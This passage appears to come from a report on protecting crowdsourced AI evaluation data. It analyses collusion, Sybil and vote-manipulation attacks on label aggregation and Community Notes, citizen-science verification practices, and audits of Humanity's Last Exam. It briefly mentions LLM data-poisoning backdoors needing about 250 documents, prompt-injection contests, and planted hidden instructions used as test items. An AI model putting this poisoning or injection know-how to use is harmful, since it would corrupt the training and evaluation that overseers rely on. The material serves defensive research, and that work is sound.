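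Keeping the gold items secret helps only a little. Suppose the colluders lie about one topic that makes up 2% of the dataset. If the organisers draw 50 gold items at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them concerns that topic. If one does, a single wrong answer in 50 looks like an ordinary mistake. The organisers can catch this kind of liar with gold items only if they guess which topics somebody might want to falsify and include many gold items on those topics.

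Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, tested how far such an attack could go against the Dawid-Skene model. They added simulated malicious workers to three real datasets, each with two possible labels. These workers agreed with the honest ones where the combined label was hard to overturn and lied where it was close. In the main tests, the attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest label, a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

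The attack did the most damage on photographs that workers had sorted into genuine and polite smiles. When 27% of workers were malicious, it changed nearly half of the final labels. Two malicious workers alongside 64 honest ones changed more than 10%, though each gave only 250 labels, slightly fewer than the average honest worker. Cruder attackers, who answered at random or always contradicted the estimated truth, achieved very little because the model soon gave them low reliability scores, while it gave the disguised workers high ones.

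On a set of tweets about companies, however, the same attack changed no more than about 2% of labels. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, compared with about eight for each smile. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because a set of product comparisons with only three labels per item also held up better than the smiles. Smiles are hard to judge, so honest workers were probably often split, and a split vote is easy to tip. Many safety items are like that. (Miao and colleagues counted labels that changed, and some of the changes may have corrected earlier mistakes.)

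That attacker wanted to spoil as many labels as possible, but someone attacking a safety dataset may care about only a few. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* covers both aims for projects that collect sensor readings, and its attacks again disguise the malicious workers as normal ones.

### Why open sign-up can't guarantee separate people

All these calculations count contributors, but a project with open sign-up really counts accounts. In 2002 Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether computers in a network could tell, without a trusted authority, that two unfamiliar identities belong to different machines. The only direct test is to demand something that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

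- An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as $\rho$ participants.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, one attacker can pass as any number of participants by taking them in turn.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones and $q$ vouchers are enough, then $q$ attackers can admit any number of false identities.
- If members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even an attacker with minimal resources can collect enough vouchers for several identities.

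The argument carries over to volunteers fairly directly. A project that wants to keep volunteers who can spare only half an hour a week can't require more than that per account, so an attacker working 40 hours a week could run 80 accounts. Volunteers also join at different times, so an attacker can pass the same entry quiz again later with another account. Vote rigging on the voting site Chatbot Arena (now Arena) exploits the same openness.

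Douceur concluded that only an authority that ties each identity to one participant can rule out Sybil attacks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that, in practice, someone has to check people manually or in person, and that the authority must also detect and cancel stolen identities. Requiring a phone number hands part of this job to phone companies, which will sell several numbers to one person. So most open projects can make false accounts more expensive but can't exclude them. Even perfect identity checks would not stop real people from agreeing to lie.

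### A guarantee that survives a hostile majority

Organisers can still get a guarantee if they judge some of the items themselves. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proved this for a project with $n$ contributors and $n$ items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. A share $\alpha$ of the contributors is reliable. The rest may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The organisers want to select the best share $\beta$ of the items, and will accept an average quality up to $\epsilon$ below that of the true best share.

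Vetting can succeed even when most contributors are hostile, because reliable people roughly agree about which items are good and so form one large group with similar preferences. If 30% of contributors are reliable, at most three separate groups of that size can exist. The organisers rate a random sample of items and choose the contributors whose preferences best match their own.

The people vetting the data need some ratings of their own whenever fewer than half of the contributors are reliable. Otherwise, hostile contributors could copy the pattern of honest ratings but shuffle which item gets which rating. The two groups would look equally consistent, so the contributed ratings alone would not show which group was honest.

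Finding the groups is hard because two contributors in a large project rarely rate the same items. The method therefore estimates each person's missing preferences, assuming the full table contains only a few distinct patterns. It also limits how many items each person can favour, so a spammer who rates half of everything highly doesn't gain extra influence.

The method succeeds with a probability of at least 99% if each contributor rates $k$ items and the organisers rate $k_0$, where

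$$k \geq \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\right), \qquad k_0 \geq \Omega\!\left(\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}\right)$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". Surprisingly, neither number grows with the size of the dataset.

The theorem requires an enormous number of ratings, though. If the unknown constants were 1, a project with 40% reliable contributors that keeps the best half of its items, with a tolerance of 0.1, would need about 780 ratings from the organisers and about 310,000 from each contributor. Steinhardt and colleagues think that the number for contributors can probably be reduced, while the number for organisers is already close to the minimum. For now, the theorem shows that a modest number of trusted ratings can in principle overcome a hostile majority, but it doesn't give a volunteer project a practical estimate of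 how many ratings it needs.

Some of its conditions are still useful in practice. The organisers assign items at random, so colluders can't all choose the same target. They also make their own ratings last, so nobody can adapt to them. Contributors who are right 60% of the time count as reliable, although the guarantee then allows a quality loss of $6\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$. Reliable contributors must also make independent errors and broadly share the organisers' ranking, so an honest minority with a different view of harm would look like another group to reject.

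False accounts remain a problem because $\alpha$ is a share of accounts, and halving $\alpha$ multiplies each contributor's work by eight. The guarantee also covers only average quality, so it can't rule out a backdoor. With 50,000 selected training items and a tolerance of 1%, as many as 500 could be worthless or malicious. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor the models it tested.

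### Paying people for informative agreement

Peer prediction is meant to pay contributors most for honesty when nobody can check their answers. In the simplest version, output agreement, a contributor's score is the share of questions on which they agree with another contributor (*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, 2025). Contributors who all answer "safe" without reading anything therefore get a perfect score. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to start reading. The first peer prediction payments, designed by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser in 2005, also have an uninformative equilibrium that pays strictly more than honesty, according to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020).

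In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh found a remedy for questions with two possible answers. Their method pays two people for agreeing on the same item and subtracts how often their answers match on different items. Suppose half of the items are unsafe and honest volunteers are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The average payments are:

| What both volunteers do | Output agreement | Agreement on the same item minus agreement on different items |
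|---|---|---|
| Judge each item honestly | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Always answer "safe" | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answer "unsafe" if the text has an odd number of words | 1 | 0.5 |

The subtraction removes the reward for always answering "safe". *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the idea to more than two labels with a method called Correlated Agreement. Under this method, no other equilibrium rewards contributors more than honest reporting, and answering without looking at the item always earns a smaller reward. The designer must know which pairs of labels tend to occur together, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) points out, or estimate this from answers to many items.

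The last row of the table shows what remains unsolved. These guarantees assume that volunteers have no information about an item beyond their own judgement of it. Colluders who base their answers on an agreed but irrelevant feature of the text can earn more than honest people while telling the organisers nothing about safety. The reward for honesty also nearly vanishes when unsafe items are rare. If only 2% are unsafe, honest volunteers in the same example earn about 0.014 instead of 0.18, because most answers would match anyway. An attacker who wants a dangerous item labelled "safe" may not care about the payment. Peer prediction therefore works better against laziness than against deliberate sabotage.

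### Requiring agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, asks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A program then models the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

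Here $\mu$ is a baseline, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are where the user and the note fall on a single scale of viewpoint, which usually resembles political left and right. The note's helpfulness, $i_n$, is the support that these other terms don't explain. X shows a note only if $i_n$ exceeds about 0.40. The technique is called matrix factorisation because it explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each row and column.

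The program chooses the numbers that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times heavier on $i_n$ than on $f_n$, so the program tends to attribute one-sided support to viewpoint. For example, put two camps at $f_u = 0.5$ and $f_u = -0.5$, and let $\mu + i_u$ be 0.2 for everyone. With the standard penalties of 0.15 and 0.03 applied to each rating, the results are:

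| Ratings of the note | Share rating it helpful | $i_n$ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camp only, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.33 | No |
| 80 from one camp "helpful", 20 from the other "not helpful" | 80% | 0.28 | No |
| 50 from each camp, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.70 | Yes |

A large crowd from one side can't get a note shown just by voting for it. But the program infers each account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so colluders can rate older notes as if they were split evenly between the two camps, then all support the same note.

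Selvam, Baxter and colleagues measured this weakness in X's published data in *Gaming Consensus* (2026). Among recent notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, fewer than ten extra ratings could push 7.0–10.7% over the threshold, depending on how extreme the false viewpoints could be. No note that already counted as clearly unhelpful was that easy to move. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If all the raters are on one side and like the note, a harsh rating from someone further out on that side makes viewpoint appear to matter more, which raises the estimated support at the centre of the scale.

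They put the price of manipulating one note at about $30, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers. This leaves out the ratings that establish the false viewpoints. Each account in their simulation cast 100 of these, which would add about $50 at their rate of five cents per rating, but the total would still be cheap. The estimates cover only the core formula, and X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, which gave them good access but also an interest in the result.

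X has since added a defence they proposed. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings X requested from a sample of contributors, and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the ordinary one. If each account has a 1% chance of being asked, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts. Safety projects could easily copy this by assigning items at random instead of letting contributors choose them.

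Colluding raters can also hide helpful notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open code on simulated ratings. When about 20% of raters coordinated against helpful notes from one side, virtually none of those notes appeared, while notes from the other side were unaffected. With polarised raters, as few as 5% could be enough. The code removes raters who disagree too often with the final verdicts, but this filter failed when about 12% of raters independently marked down every helpful note, because their ratings had shifted the verdicts. These percentages amount to many people on a big platform, but only a few in a small volunteer project.

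Another possible improvement is to weight each rater by how well their ratings track quality once viewpoint is accounted for. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, tested this by adding coordinated attacks to 45 million real ratings. The weighting reduced the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores by 8–39%, so the typical change shrank by only about 4–22%. Goyal et al. acknowledge that an attacker could rate honestly to build up a high weight and then use it against a few targets, as the disguised colluders do with gold items.

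The Community Notes rule could also miss unsafe content if applied to safety labels. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, Black raters were much more likely than White raters to say "unsafe". A rule that accepts "unsafe" only when both groups agree could treat that gap as a difference in viewpoint and leave the conversation unflagged. A cautious project could reverse the rule and require agreement across groups before it labels anything "safe". Colluders who wanted to clear a dangerous item would then have to pass as members of every group, while any single group could still block the "safe" label.

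## Field studies: how citizen science checks its volunteers

Volunteers have counted birds for the Christmas Bird Count since 1900, so citizen science has had far longer than AI research to work out how to check strangers' contributions. Most projects still rely on experts to check the records.

### What most projects do

*Mechanisms for Data Quality and Validation in Citizen Science* (Wiggins, Newman and colleagues, 2011) reports how 60 projects said they check their data. Most were small or medium-sized North American projects that collect observations. The survey's response rate was low, somewhere between 8% and 22%. For *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data* (2021), Baker, Drury and colleagues looked for public information on how 259 ecological schemes verify records, and found it for 142.

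| Method | Wiggins and colleagues, 60 projects | Baker and colleagues, 142 schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts check records | 77% | 83% |
| Several volunteers judge the same thing, or the community agrees | 23% | 17% |
| Automatic filters | 18% | 10% |
| Control items with known answers | 3% | – |

The columns add up to more than 100% because many projects combine methods. In Baker and colleagues' review, every scheme with automatic checks also used another method.

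For 117 schemes, or 45%, Baker and colleagues found no information on how records were checked. These schemes were less likely to require a photograph, recording or specimen, and records without one are the hardest to check later. Some may have good informal checks, since members of a small group often know and trust one another.

Schemes also tend to judge the record more than the person. Baker and colleagues found 105 schemes that considered the species, such as how easily people confuse it with another, and 86 that considered the place, date or habitat. Only 13 considered the recorder's expertise. The Dawid-Skene model instead weights answers by who gave them. Ecologists can often manage without that because they know a lot about where and when a species should appear.

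Experts make mistakes too. *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) reports that volunteers typically identify 70–95% of species correctly, but that professionals in one plant survey identified only 88%. Experts examining city trees agreed on the species 98% of the time and on the tree's condition 89%. Condition is the better comparison for a safety label because both are partly matters of opinion.

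### Snapshot Serengeti: repeat until enough people agree

Snapshot Serengeti shows volunteers photographs from 225 automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park. They choose from 48 species and groups or click "nothing here". There is no "don't know" button, because people overused it in an early test. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015), in *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*, give the rules for when the website stops showing an image (strictly, a burst of one to three photographs). It does so when any of these happens:

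- The first five people all answer "nothing here".
- Ten people in total answer "nothing here".
- Ten people name the same species or combination of species.
- Twenty-five people have named a species, whether or not they agree.

The most common answer then becomes the label. For one image, ten people said spotted hyena, two said warthog, one said jackal and one said wildcat. The project retired the image after the tenth "hyena" answer. Volunteers classified images faster than the cameras took them, so the project showed many images again, and those with animals ended up with 11 to 57 answers each.

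Five experts then classified 4,149 of the images, and the volunteers' combined answers matched theirs on 96.6%. In 65 of the 142 mismatches, the volunteers named the wrong species, and in 42 they missed one of two species in the picture. Another 30 mismatches were on images that the experts couldn't identify.

The average is so high partly because common animals dominate. Volunteers correctly identified 99.3% of wildebeest, but only 82% of Grant's gazelles and 15 of 20 topi, a kind of antelope. In a later analysis of images with a single species, *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) found 97.9% agreement with experts overall. Misses and false alarms were more common for rare species, and the rare category is usually the most important one for a safety project.

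The expert check probably overstates the volunteers' accuracy a little. Two project members re-examined every image on which an expert and the volunteers disagreed, but they re-examined images on which the two agreed only if an expert had marked them as difficult. The review could therefore easily turn a mismatch into a match, but seldom the reverse. The experts also saw only images containing animals, so the check can't measure how many animals the "nothing here" rules discarded.

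The project measures disagreement with an evenness score. If $p_i$ is the share of votes for species $i$, and volunteers named $S$ species, then

$$E = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln S}$$

The score is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when the votes split equally. A 14–1 split scores 0.35, while a 7–5–3 split scores 0.95. Correct labels averaged 0.45 and wrong ones 0.73, so sending high-scoring images to an expert makes good use of the expert's time. But if everyone mistakes a Grant's gazelle for a Thomson's gazelle, the score is 0 and the image isn't sent to an expert.

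Swanson and colleagues also drew random subsets of the answers to see how many volunteers an image needs. Five volunteers labeled 90% of images correctly, compared with 98% for the full set of answers, which averaged about 27 per image. According to Kosmala and colleagues, a single answer was right 88.6% of the time. If five people that accurate made mistakes independently, their majority would be right almost 99% of the time. The gap between 99% and 90% is rough because the figures come from different calculations, but it fits the crowdworker data, where mistakes clustered on difficult items.

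### Space Warps: gold items and a running probability

Snapshot Serengeti counts all volunteers equally, whereas Space Warps weights them by their performance on gold items. Space Warps volunteers look for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies that bend light. Marshall, Verma and colleagues (*Space Warps*, 2015) expected only about 100 lenses among 430,000 images. Around 37,000 people made 11 million classifications in eight months.

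The team made some gold items by adding simulated lenses to real images and chose others from images in which experts had found no lens. Two in five of a newcomer's images were gold items, and this share fell gradually to one in ten. After answering each gold item, volunteers immediately learned whether they were right.

A program uses these answers to estimate two numbers for each volunteer: how often they spot a lens, and how often they correctly pass an image without one. Every ordinary image starts with a probability of 0.02% of containing a lens. Each new answer changes the odds:

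$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{lens})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{no lens})}$$

If a volunteer is right 80% of the time on both kinds of image, a "lens" answer multiplies the odds that the image contains a lens by four, and a "no lens" answer divides them by four. The project counted an image as a detection when the probability of a lens rose above 95%, and stopped showing it when the probability fell below one in ten million. With such volunteers, an image would need nine "lens" answers in a row to reach the upper threshold, but only six "no lens" answers to reach the lower one. Real images typically needed about ten answers.

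Newcomers start at 50% on both numbers, so their answers carry no weight until they have done some gold items. This is useful against throwaway accounts but does little against someone who answers the gold items honestly and lies later, as in the disguised attacks on the Dawid-Skene model.

The weighted method found about 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues recalculated the results with equal votes, they never found 80% in the first round, or 60% in a harder second round. That is a much bigger gain than GLAD or MACE achieved over majority voting, perhaps because lenses are rare and most people had never seen one. However, the team scored both methods on the same gold items the program had already used to rate the volunteers.

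The result on real lenses was less impressive. *Space Warps II. New Gravitational Lens Candidates from the CFHTLS* (2015) reports that volunteers recovered about 65% of the lenses already known in those images. Using only the most expert volunteers would have raised this to 80%, but with more false alarms. The team had deliberately left out hard-to-see simulated lenses because the gold items were also meant to teach volunteers. A safety project that writes only obvious gold items would overestimate its volunteers in the same way.

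Marshall and colleagues partly dealt with this in the second round by removing the most obvious simulated lenses and taking their lens-free gold items from the first round's false alarms. Safety projects could also turn items that earlier contributors got wrong into gold items for later ones.

### eBird: automatic filters, then a human

eBird, which collects birdwatchers' sightings from around the world, usually can't show the same evidence to 25 people. Often only one person saw the bird, and it has flown away. eBird instead checks whether each report is plausible:

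1. A birdwatcher submits a checklist with the place, date, species and number of birds.
2. A filter compares each number with the maximum that local experts expect at that place and date. In Lubbock County, Texas, a report of more than 50 horned larks in June exceeds the limit. The limit for common ravens is zero all year, so the filter flags every report of one.
3. The website asks for details of anything unusual, preferably with a photograph or sound recording.
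4. A volunteer reviewer with local knowledge accepts the record or marks it "unconfirmed". The public can't see a flagged record unless a reviewer accepts it.

eBird's reviewers can hide a record but can't change it. When local experts revise a filter, eBird runs all the old records from that region through it, so the new filter may catch a mistake years after the first one missed it.

*Emergent Filters* (Kelling, Yu and colleagues, 2011) reports that eBird's filters flagged 4% of 18 million observations in 2010, and that reviewers rejected 1.5% of the flagged records, or 10,800. The rejection rate was much higher in 2017, when reviewers invalidated about 43% of flagged records. Neither rate measures eBird's overall accuracy, because reviewers mostly see what the filters flag. Swanson and colleagues point out that this approach leaves no way to verify a plausible mistake. Filters also can't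 detect birds that observers failed to report. In parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca, Christopher Wood of eBird described missed birds as a bigger challenge than false reports.

Kelling and colleagues tried to catch more plausible mistakes in one county of New York State. They replaced the experts' limits with ones calculated from past checklists, which flagged any species that few people reported at that time of year. This produced more than 3,000 flags, compared with 750 under the experts' filter. They then let through unusual reports from people a second model rated as experienced, which brought the total back to about the old level. The remaining flags caught subtler errors, such as novices reporting American tree sparrows too early in the autumn, probably after seeing the similar chipping sparrow.

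Accepting unusual claims from trusted people saves reviewers' time but gives colluders a reason to earn that trust. Kelling and colleagues warn against accepting everything from one class of users, though their concern is honest error. They also note that someone may be an expert in their home area and much less reliable elsewhere.

### iNaturalist: agreement among users

iNaturalist users post photographs and recordings of any wild organism for others to identify. An observation can become "Research Grade" if it has a date, a location and a photograph or recording, and more than two thirds of the people identifying it agree on the species. At least two people must agree, but the person who posted the observation counts as one of them, so one other person can be enough.

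iNaturalist has tested the results several times by asking people with relevant expertise to identify a sample of observations. iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment Update* (2017) reported that 92% were correct, based on more than 3,000 expert identifications. A new series of experiments followed in 2024. The first is the subject of iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of research grade observations to be 95% correct*. The second, from iNaturalist (2024), put Research Grade observations at 97% and those still needing identification at 79%. For the third, iNaturalist (2024) enlisted more than 2,750 validators to check a sample of 10,000 observations, and the Research Grade figure was again 95%.

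Agreement is informative, although easily recognised species probably attract it sooner, which would account for part of the gap between 97% and 79%. Of the 13 Research Grade observations that were wrong in the first 2024 experiment, eight belonged to a different branch of the tree of life from the one users had chosen. In another three, users had been more specific than the validators thought the evidence allowed. Contributors to safety labelling can make this second kind of mistake when they agree on a precise category of harm but the text supports only a broader one.

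These experiments depend on the validators being right, and iNaturalist's *Journal archives for January 2024* (2024) explains that the calculation assumes they are. Validators may also tend to confirm a name they can already see. In *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, Loarie (2017) proposed a "blind" tool for the 2017 experiment that would keep the community's opinions from influencing the experts. Any safety project could copy this precaution.

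The average may also hide a change over time. A user who studied a later experiment wrote in *Accuracy Experiment*, a post on the iNaturalist forum, that the shares of incorrect and uncertain identifications seemed to rise gradually from older to newer observations. Newer observations have had less time to be corrected, so users aren't necessarily getting worse. Expert time makes a difference. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes an organised drive in which experts added more than 5,000 Research Grade identifications of plants and narrowed over 2,400 vague ones to a species.

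### The bias that nobody could outvote

All four systems can miss a mistake that nearly everyone makes. The clearest example is Galaxy Zoo, which asked the public to classify galaxies by shape. Volunteers recorded whether a spiral galaxy's arms wind like the letter S or the letter Z. The two should be about equally common as seen from Earth, unless the universe has a preferred direction.

In *Galaxy Zoo*, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) had an average of 39 votes per galaxy. Among galaxies where more than 80% of voters agreed, they counted 18,471 S-wise and 17,100 Z-wise. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference. Giving more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority hardly changed the results. The Dawid-Skene model would also have missed the problem.

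They therefore put 91,303 galaxies back on the website, both unflipped and as mirror images. Mirroring turns every S into a Z, so a real excess of S-wise galaxies should have become an excess of Z-wise ones. Instead, volunteers again reported more S-wise galaxies. In a representative part of the sample, the numbers with clear agreement were:

| Images | S-wise | Z-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Unflipped | 923 | 839 |
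| Mirrored | 905 | 864 |
| Same galaxy passes both ways | 739 | 739 |

These counts make it possible to separate the volunteers' bias from the sky. Let $t$ be the true ratio of S-wise to Z-wise galaxies, and let $b$ be how much more readily volunteers recognise an S than a Z. The unflipped images should show a ratio of $R_1 = bt$, and the mirrored ones $R_2 = b/t$. So

$$b = \sqrt{R_1R_2} = \sqrt{1.10 \times 1.05} \approx 1.07, \qquad t = \sqrt{R_1/R_2} \approx 1.02$$

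Volunteers were about 7% more likely to register an S. The remaining 2% could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

Eight years later, Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016) showed in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding* that volunteers almost never disagreed about which way the arms turned. The bias arose when volunteers were unsure whether a galaxy had visible arms. Those who saw arms in such a galaxy were slightly more likely to report S-wise arms, so more S-wise galaxies passed the threshold for counting as spirals. When software chose the spirals without using their direction, the excess disappeared, even if humans still judged the direction.

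This kind of bias would be easy to miss in a safety dataset. Suppose contributors notice insults against one group more readily than insults against another. Every insult they mark may really be an insult, so checking the marked items would reveal no errors, but the dataset would still contain too few insults against the second group.

One dissenting paper, *Large-scale asymmetry in the distribution of galaxy spin directions* (2023), argues that the mirrored sample is too small to rule out a slight real asymmetry. That seems fair, since Land and colleagues could only limit any real excess to about 2% of the galaxies. But the volunteers' bias is hard to dispute, and its cause is unknown. It could be human vision or the design of the web page.

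### How often do volunteers lie?

There is very little evidence on deliberate falsification by volunteers. Wiggins and colleagues mention "malfeasance (gaming the system)" once, in a list of possible sources of error, and neither their survey nor Baker and colleagues' review includes a count of fabricated records. Land and colleagues considered malicious voters in one paragraph. They argued that nobody could do much damage with one vote per galaxy, and that the S-wise excess appeared across users generally. That answers the question of whether malicious voters caused the excess, but a one-vote limit wouldn't stop a Sybil attack, in which one person votes from many accounts.

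The accuracy experiments can't fill the gap because they test whether the name fits the evidence, not whether the evidence is genuine. If somebody uploaded a convincing AI-generated image of a heron to iNaturalist and labelled it "heron", a validator would probably mark it correct. A real photograph with a false location could pass too. The 95% and 97% figures from 2024 therefore don't show how many fake or AI-generated records the site contains. Neither do the older studies, most of which predate convincing image generators. Fabrication may be rare, or projects may seldom look for it.

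Even solid evidence that volunteers rarely falsify data in citizen science would be only mildly reassuring for AI evaluation, because the motives differ. Swanson and colleagues say that volunteers on Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Snapshot Serengeti, mostly want to contribute to science, and there is little to gain from deliberately labeling a zebra as a wildebeest. A birdwatcher might invent a rare sighting for prestige, but eBird shows unconfirmed sightings only to the people who reported them. By contrast, the prompt injection contest offered cash prizes, and a high place on Arena can be commercially valuable to an AI company.

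### What safety projects can borrow

Replication is easy to adopt and catches independent mistakes, but the rule for retiring items needs care. Under Snapshot Serengeti's rules, one person with five accounts could remove an image by reaching it first and clicking "nothing here" from each account. A safety project that retired items after five "safe" votes would have the same weakness. Assigning items at random, hiding votes, and requiring more agreement to clear an item than to send it to an expert would all help.

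Gold items work best when the organisers can build the right answer into the item. Space Warps could do this because physics determines what a lens looks like. A safety project can plant a known flaw in a piece of code or hide an instruction in an email, then see whether contributors find it. Organisers can't build in the answer to whether a joke is demeaning, so gold items for questions like that should come from cases that the project's written policy clearly covers.

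Organisers can apply almost the same test as mirroring to votes between two models by swapping the left and right answers. If a model wins 55% of its votes when its answer is on the left and 49% when it is on the right, a fair estimate is 52%, and the six-point gap shows that voters favour the answer on the left. Organisers can also paraphrase an item without changing its meaning, or swap the group that a remark targets. These changes need more thought than mirroring a galaxy, because they may change the right answer. For example, the DICES conversation about a lynching tree would have a different meaning if it were about any other tree.

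An AI safety evaluation project can use plausibility filters if it has enough past data to establish what is normal. It could flag a label that differs sharply from those on similar items, or a contributor who clears far more items than others do. As at eBird, a flag should prompt a request for an explanation and then a human decision, because newly discovered attacks and honest minority opinions both look unusual. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend that automatic checks or the community handle most ecological records, and that experts review only the records those checks flag.

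Experts can verify a contribution only if there is something to check it against, as there is for some safety contributions. If a contributor claims that a prompt makes a model reveal a password, the organisers can run the prompt again, ideally several times, because a model's answers vary, and soon, because companies replace their models. They can also run contributed code in an isolated environment. But when the question is whether a reply is harmful, an expert has no observable fact, such as a bird's species, to check the contributor's judgment against.

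## Audits: how many contributed test questions turn out to be wrong

Exam questions in science and mathematics usually have an answer that an expert can check. Several teams have rechecked published AI tests made of such questions and counted the mistakes. The tests measure capability, not safety, but the audits show how often even highly qualified contributors supply a faulty question or a wrong answer key, and how many of these faults the organisers miss.

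### How Humanity's Last Exam collected its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI designed it to be hard for the strongest models. They invited anyone to submit questions and offered a $500,000 prize pool. According to the research group Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. About 80% of the questions need an exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice.

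Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) submitted each question with an answer and a rationale explaining how to reach it. A question went forward only if leading models failed to answer it. The paper reports about 70,000 attempts, of which the models failed roughly 13,000. Expert reviewers then helped the organisers narrow these down to the final 2,500. But reviewers didn't have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. In that time a reviewer can see whether a question is clear and suitably advanced, but can seldom solve a graduate-level problem.

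### Three audits of one exam

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using both human and AI review. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when judged against published research. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

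The exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, give a lower estimate, with experts disagreeing with 15.4% of answers overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Part of the difference is probably in what each team looked for, since a published paper can contradict an answer that most experts would still accept. The rate also depends on the counting rule, and Phan and colleagues get 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed.

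Suppose three experts review a question whose answer key is correct, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. About 27% of such questions will receive at least one rejection, but only 3% will be rejected by a majority. Counting a question as wrong whenever any reviewer rejects it therefore adds the reviewers' mistakes to the contributors'. However, requiring a majority can miss an error that only the best-informed reviewer notices.

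The most thorough audit came from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in two stages. First, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts decided whether to keep it unchanged. Second, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and internal experts chose between the corrections or combined them. A repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test.

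| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired and verified again | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Zhai and colleagues passed a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound; finding no fault wasn't enough. The 73% figure is therefore not the share of the exam that was wrong. Many repairs changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect scores. The team labelled a question "uncertain" if settling it would require unstated assumptions, outside references, knowledge it lacked or the resolution of an expert dispute. Most of the engineering and humanities questions that failed the first stage were uncertain.

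The models' scores allow a better estimate of how many questions had faults that mattered. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.94 percentage points on the questions whose wording or key had changed, and 7.78 points on the full set. If all of the gain came from the changed questions, they must have made up

$$\frac{7.78}{29.94} \approx 26\%$$

of the total. Four other models also give 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%. So roughly a quarter of the questions in this comparison, which covered only those without images, had a faulty statement or key, before counting any uncertain ones as errors.

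Some of the errors are plain. One medical question asked where the damage lay in a patient with a completely paralysed eye nerve, and the answer key gave the reticular formation instead of the midbrain. Another question, about a technique in which one language model proposes words and a second accepts or rejects them, asked for the expected acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that the two models may use different computing routines that produce slightly different numbers, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

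Correcting the exam raised every model's score by about 8 to 12 points. The ranking stayed almost the same, but the gaps between models changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking by 5.1 points on the original questions and 1.8 on the corrected ones. Alibaba had an interest in the result, but its model gained slightly less than the average.

### Why keeping only hard questions concentrates errors

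The selection filter probably explains much of this. A model can "fail" a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the filter doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Take 1,000 submissions, of which 5%, or 50, have a wrong key. Assume that the models never happen to give the same wrong answer as the key, so all 50 survive. Of the 950 sound questions, the models solve 90%, or 855, leaving 95. The survivors are then 50 wrong questions and 95 sound ones, and 34% of them are wrong. In general, if a share $e$ of submissions is wrong and the models solve a share $q$ of the sound ones, the share of wrong questions among the survivors is

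$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-q)}$$

The better the models, the worse the result. With $e$ fixed at 5%:

| Sound questions that models solve | Surviving questions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
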